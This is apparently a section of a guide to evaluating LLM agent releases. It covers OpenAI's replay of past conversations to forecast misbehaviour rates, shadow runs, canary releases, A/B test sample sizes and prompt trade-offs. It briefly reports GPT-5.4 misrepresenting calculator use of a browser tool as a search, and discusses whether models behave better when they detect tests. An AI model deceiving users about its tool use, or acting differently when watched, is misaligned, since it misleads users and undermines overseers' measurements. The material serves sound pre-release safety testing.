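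### OpenAI's replay of past conversations

A test made from one failure shows whether that failure returns. To estimate how often a new model will misbehave overall, OpenAI replays ordinary conversations, an approach it has developed since December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message.
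2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Use automated graders to count known kinds of bad behaviour, and an automated audit to look for new kinds.
4. After release, take the same measurements on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers fixed their forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would show each behaviour before anyone looked at the real rates, although the forecasts included a change to the method made after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

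The forecasts tracked the real rates well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for this behaviour was 1.7 in 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

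The method's advantage over simpler forecasts depends on how much behaviour changed. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests, which were made from prompts that had previously caused bad behaviour. For GPT-5.4, replay also estimated the rate better than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed this much. Across all 20 behaviours, it was more accurate for only 11, and its overall score was no better than that of assuming no change. Developers don't know before release which rates will change, so the overall result is the fairer guide to how much to trust a new forecast. Replay is still more useful for a release decision than assuming no change, which can never predict that a bad behaviour will become more common.

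The models rarely recognised the replays as tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and 99–100% of ordinary tests. Replay therefore largely avoids the problem that models might behave better when they detect a test.

Agents are harder to replay because of their tools. OpenAI tried the method on about 120,000 of its own staff's coding agent runs, using another model to simulate the tools. It gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge model comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources. Simulated data can look real and still be wrong, as Liu and colleagues' results show,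 but OpenAI's simulator could avoid many such errors by running commands on an actual copy of the code.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The shop's wrong refunds are much more common than that. If they occur once in 1,000 runs, replaying 20,000 runs would produce about 20 of them and cost about $330 in model usage. The shop would also have to pay for scoring the runs and allow for the judge's errors.

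### Shadow runs, canary releases and A/B tests

Replay can't show how customers respond to a new version, so the shop also has to try it on live traffic. In a shadow run, the new version receives a copy of a live request, but the customer sees only the old version's answer. In a canary release, a small share of customers use the new version, and engineers watch for serious problems. An A/B test randomly assigns customers to the old or new version and compares the outcomes. A rollback restores the old version.

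| Method | What it measures | Who bears the risk | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | How the two versions differ on the same requests | No customer, if the new version can't change anything real | Enough requests to include the cases of interest |
| Canary release | Whether the new version does obvious harm | The few customers who receive it | Often one or two thousand runs, for large effects |
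| A/B test | The difference in results between versions | Everyone assigned to the worse version | Often thousands of runs per version, or many more for rare failures |
| Rollback | Nothing; it limits how long a fault lasts | Customers affected before it takes effect | None, but it needs a trigger set in advance |

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow runs for high-risk uses, with staff recording the outputs but not acting on them. This is easy for a model that only writes text, but an agent can act before anyone reads its output. If the live version refunds a customer's kettle order and the shadow version refunds their lamp order, the customer gets both refunds. Making the refund tool idempotent, so that repeating the same call has no further effect, wouldn't prevent this because the two calls name different orders.

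The shop should send all the shadow version's refunds, emails and database changes to simulated or sandboxed tools. It should also give that version credentials that can't make real changes, since an instruction not to make them may fail. Even reading live data can cause problems. If the shadow version looks up an order a few seconds after the live version does, the live version may already have refunded it. Giving the shadow version the live version's recorded lookup result avoids this.

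Both versions get the same requests, so reviewers can compare them by reading only the runs where they acted differently. But the comparison becomes unreliable after the first difference. For example, if the shadow version asks which item broke, the customer never sees the question and can't answer it.

**Canary releases.** Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* explains that a canary release looks for obvious harm, such as crashes and sudden delays, because the sample is too small to show subtle differences. With 1% of traffic and a normal failure rate of 4%, the shop would expect about 80 failures a day, but chance alone could move that to anywhere from about 63 to 97. A doubling to 160 would be clear within a day, while a rise to 90 could be chance. Google's *Canarying Releases* adds that the evaluation should be part of the release process, so that a bad result stops the rollout.

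**A/B tests.** Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the usual rule of thumb for the number of observations per version:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two failure rates and d is the difference between them. This sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. To detect a drop in the failure rate from 4% to 3%, the shop needs 16 × 0.035 × 0.965 / 0.01², or about 5,400 runs per version. With 1% of traffic on each version, this would take just under three days.

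The calculation assumes that the shop scores every run correctly. The judge in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, would flag 8% of the old version's runs and 7.25% of the new one's. To detect this smaller difference, the shop would need about 20,000 runs per version, or ten days. Runs by the same customer also tend to be similar, which increases the number needed. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, allowing for this similarity raised the number from 1,440 sessions to 3,986. The shop should assign each customer to one version, rather than assigning runs individually, so that nobody switches versions halfway through a complaint.

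The bank Nubank has used both offline tests and A/B tests for its support agents. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report that Nubank tried ten versions of an agent that handles questions about card deliveries. It used automated judges to reject weak versions, then started each remaining one at 1% of traffic. The best version improved a customer satisfaction score by 37 percentage points, and the share of problems solved without human help rose by 29 points. Some of the gain probably came from new tools, since the previous system could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person.

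Versions that did better offline generally did better with customers. The two with the largest offline improvements also had the largest gains in satisfaction, while one with little offline improvement gained almost nothing. This is encouraging evidence that offline tests can predict live results, but it comes from about ten versions made by one team, which had already used the same judges to reject other versions. The online measure was customer satisfaction, which can be high even when the agent makes a mistake, such as granting a refund the customer wasn't owed.

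*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) argues that a rollback should restore the whole configuration, not just the model. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies among the parts an agent release must identify. If the shop restores Monday's prompt but keeps Thursday's renamed order field, it creates a combination that nobody has tested. A rollback also can't recover money already paid out, and it may be impossible if the supplier has retired the old model.

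### When a better prompt makes another task worse

A change can pass the test it was written to pass and still make something else worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested this on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with five prompt versions: a minimal baseline, the baseline plus a short reminder to follow instructions, a version with general rules added to the user's message, a full "improved" system prompt, and a version with guidance written to avoid conflicts with the task. Each model did 30 cases of three tasks, which were extracting data in a strict format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following formatting instructions. The study scored the answers with fixed checks.

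| Model and task | Baseline | Reminder | General rules | Full prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, citations | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, citations | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

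With Qwen, the general rules raised the extraction score from 4 to 22 out of 30 but lowered the citation score from 26 to 9. A team that tested only extraction would have released the change as a clear improvement. The same rules slightly raised Llama's citation score, so the effect also depended on the model.

The fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance, but several smaller differences, such as Llama's fall from 19 to 16, could be. The large gains in extraction partly reflect a weak baseline that often put extra text around the required data. Commey ran each case once, generated some cases from templates, and wrote the tasks, prompts and checks alone. The citation checks looked for source markers and expected words but did not test whether the sources supported the answer. Current large models may be less sensitive to such changes. The study shows that these trade-offs can happen, but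 not how common they are.

Nubank found a milder trade-off in a much larger system when it moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. Failures fell on every offline measure except conciseness. The agent also stopped looking up customer data before answering, until the team explicitly told it to.

The shop could cause a similar problem by telling its agent to confirm the order number before every refund. This would probably prevent the kettle refund, but it would also annoy customers with only one order. Anthropic recommends testing cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't, so the shop's tests should include customers with one order, customers with two who clearly name the item, and customers with two whose complaint could apply to either.

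### Objections to tests made from past runs

Regression tests made from past failures are mainly meant to show when a new version has broken something. Anthropic expects such tests to pass nearly 100% of the time, so any drop signals a problem. Because they are based on failures that have already occurred, they are less suited to predicting overall rates. OpenAI's tests made from earlier failures did little better than chance at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. However, OpenAI says that using tests made from real incidents to improve its long-running model led to safer behaviour in use, though it gives no figures.

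For a forecast, the shop should instead replay a random sample of recent runs. Recency seems to matter. OpenAI's average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when it used public conversations from 2023 and 2024, although those users may also have differed from its current ones. Neither kind of test covers requests that customers will make only after the agent gains a new ability. Canary releases and continued monitoring are the best protection for those requests.

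Another objection is that repeatedly adjusting an agent to the same tests can raise its scores on those tests without making it better at other requests. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each with a true success rate of 80%. If their scores on 100 test cases vary independently, the best prompt will score about 87% by luck alone. The standard remedy is to set some cases aside and use them only for the final comparison. Gupta and colleagues did this when tuning their automated judges, holding back 30% of the labelled examples. A held-back set also becomes less reliable if the team checks it after every change, but a live service can keep replacing it with new runs, unlike a fixed benchmark.

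Production records leave out people who stopped using the agent, and this is the hardest objection to answer. If customers with complicated complaints give up and phone instead, the remaining chats will be easier, and a new version tested on them will look good. Excluding records for privacy can also skew the sample. OpenAI excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts may not hold for them.

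The shop can recover some of the missing information. A customer who gives up halfway still leaves a trace, so the test set should include abandoned chats. Phone calls and emails can show which problems customers raised outside the chat. In an A/B test, the shop should count everyone it assigned to each version, including those who left, and compare results such as later complaints and repeat purchases. None of these methods covers people who avoided the agent from the start, so the shop would have to ask them why.
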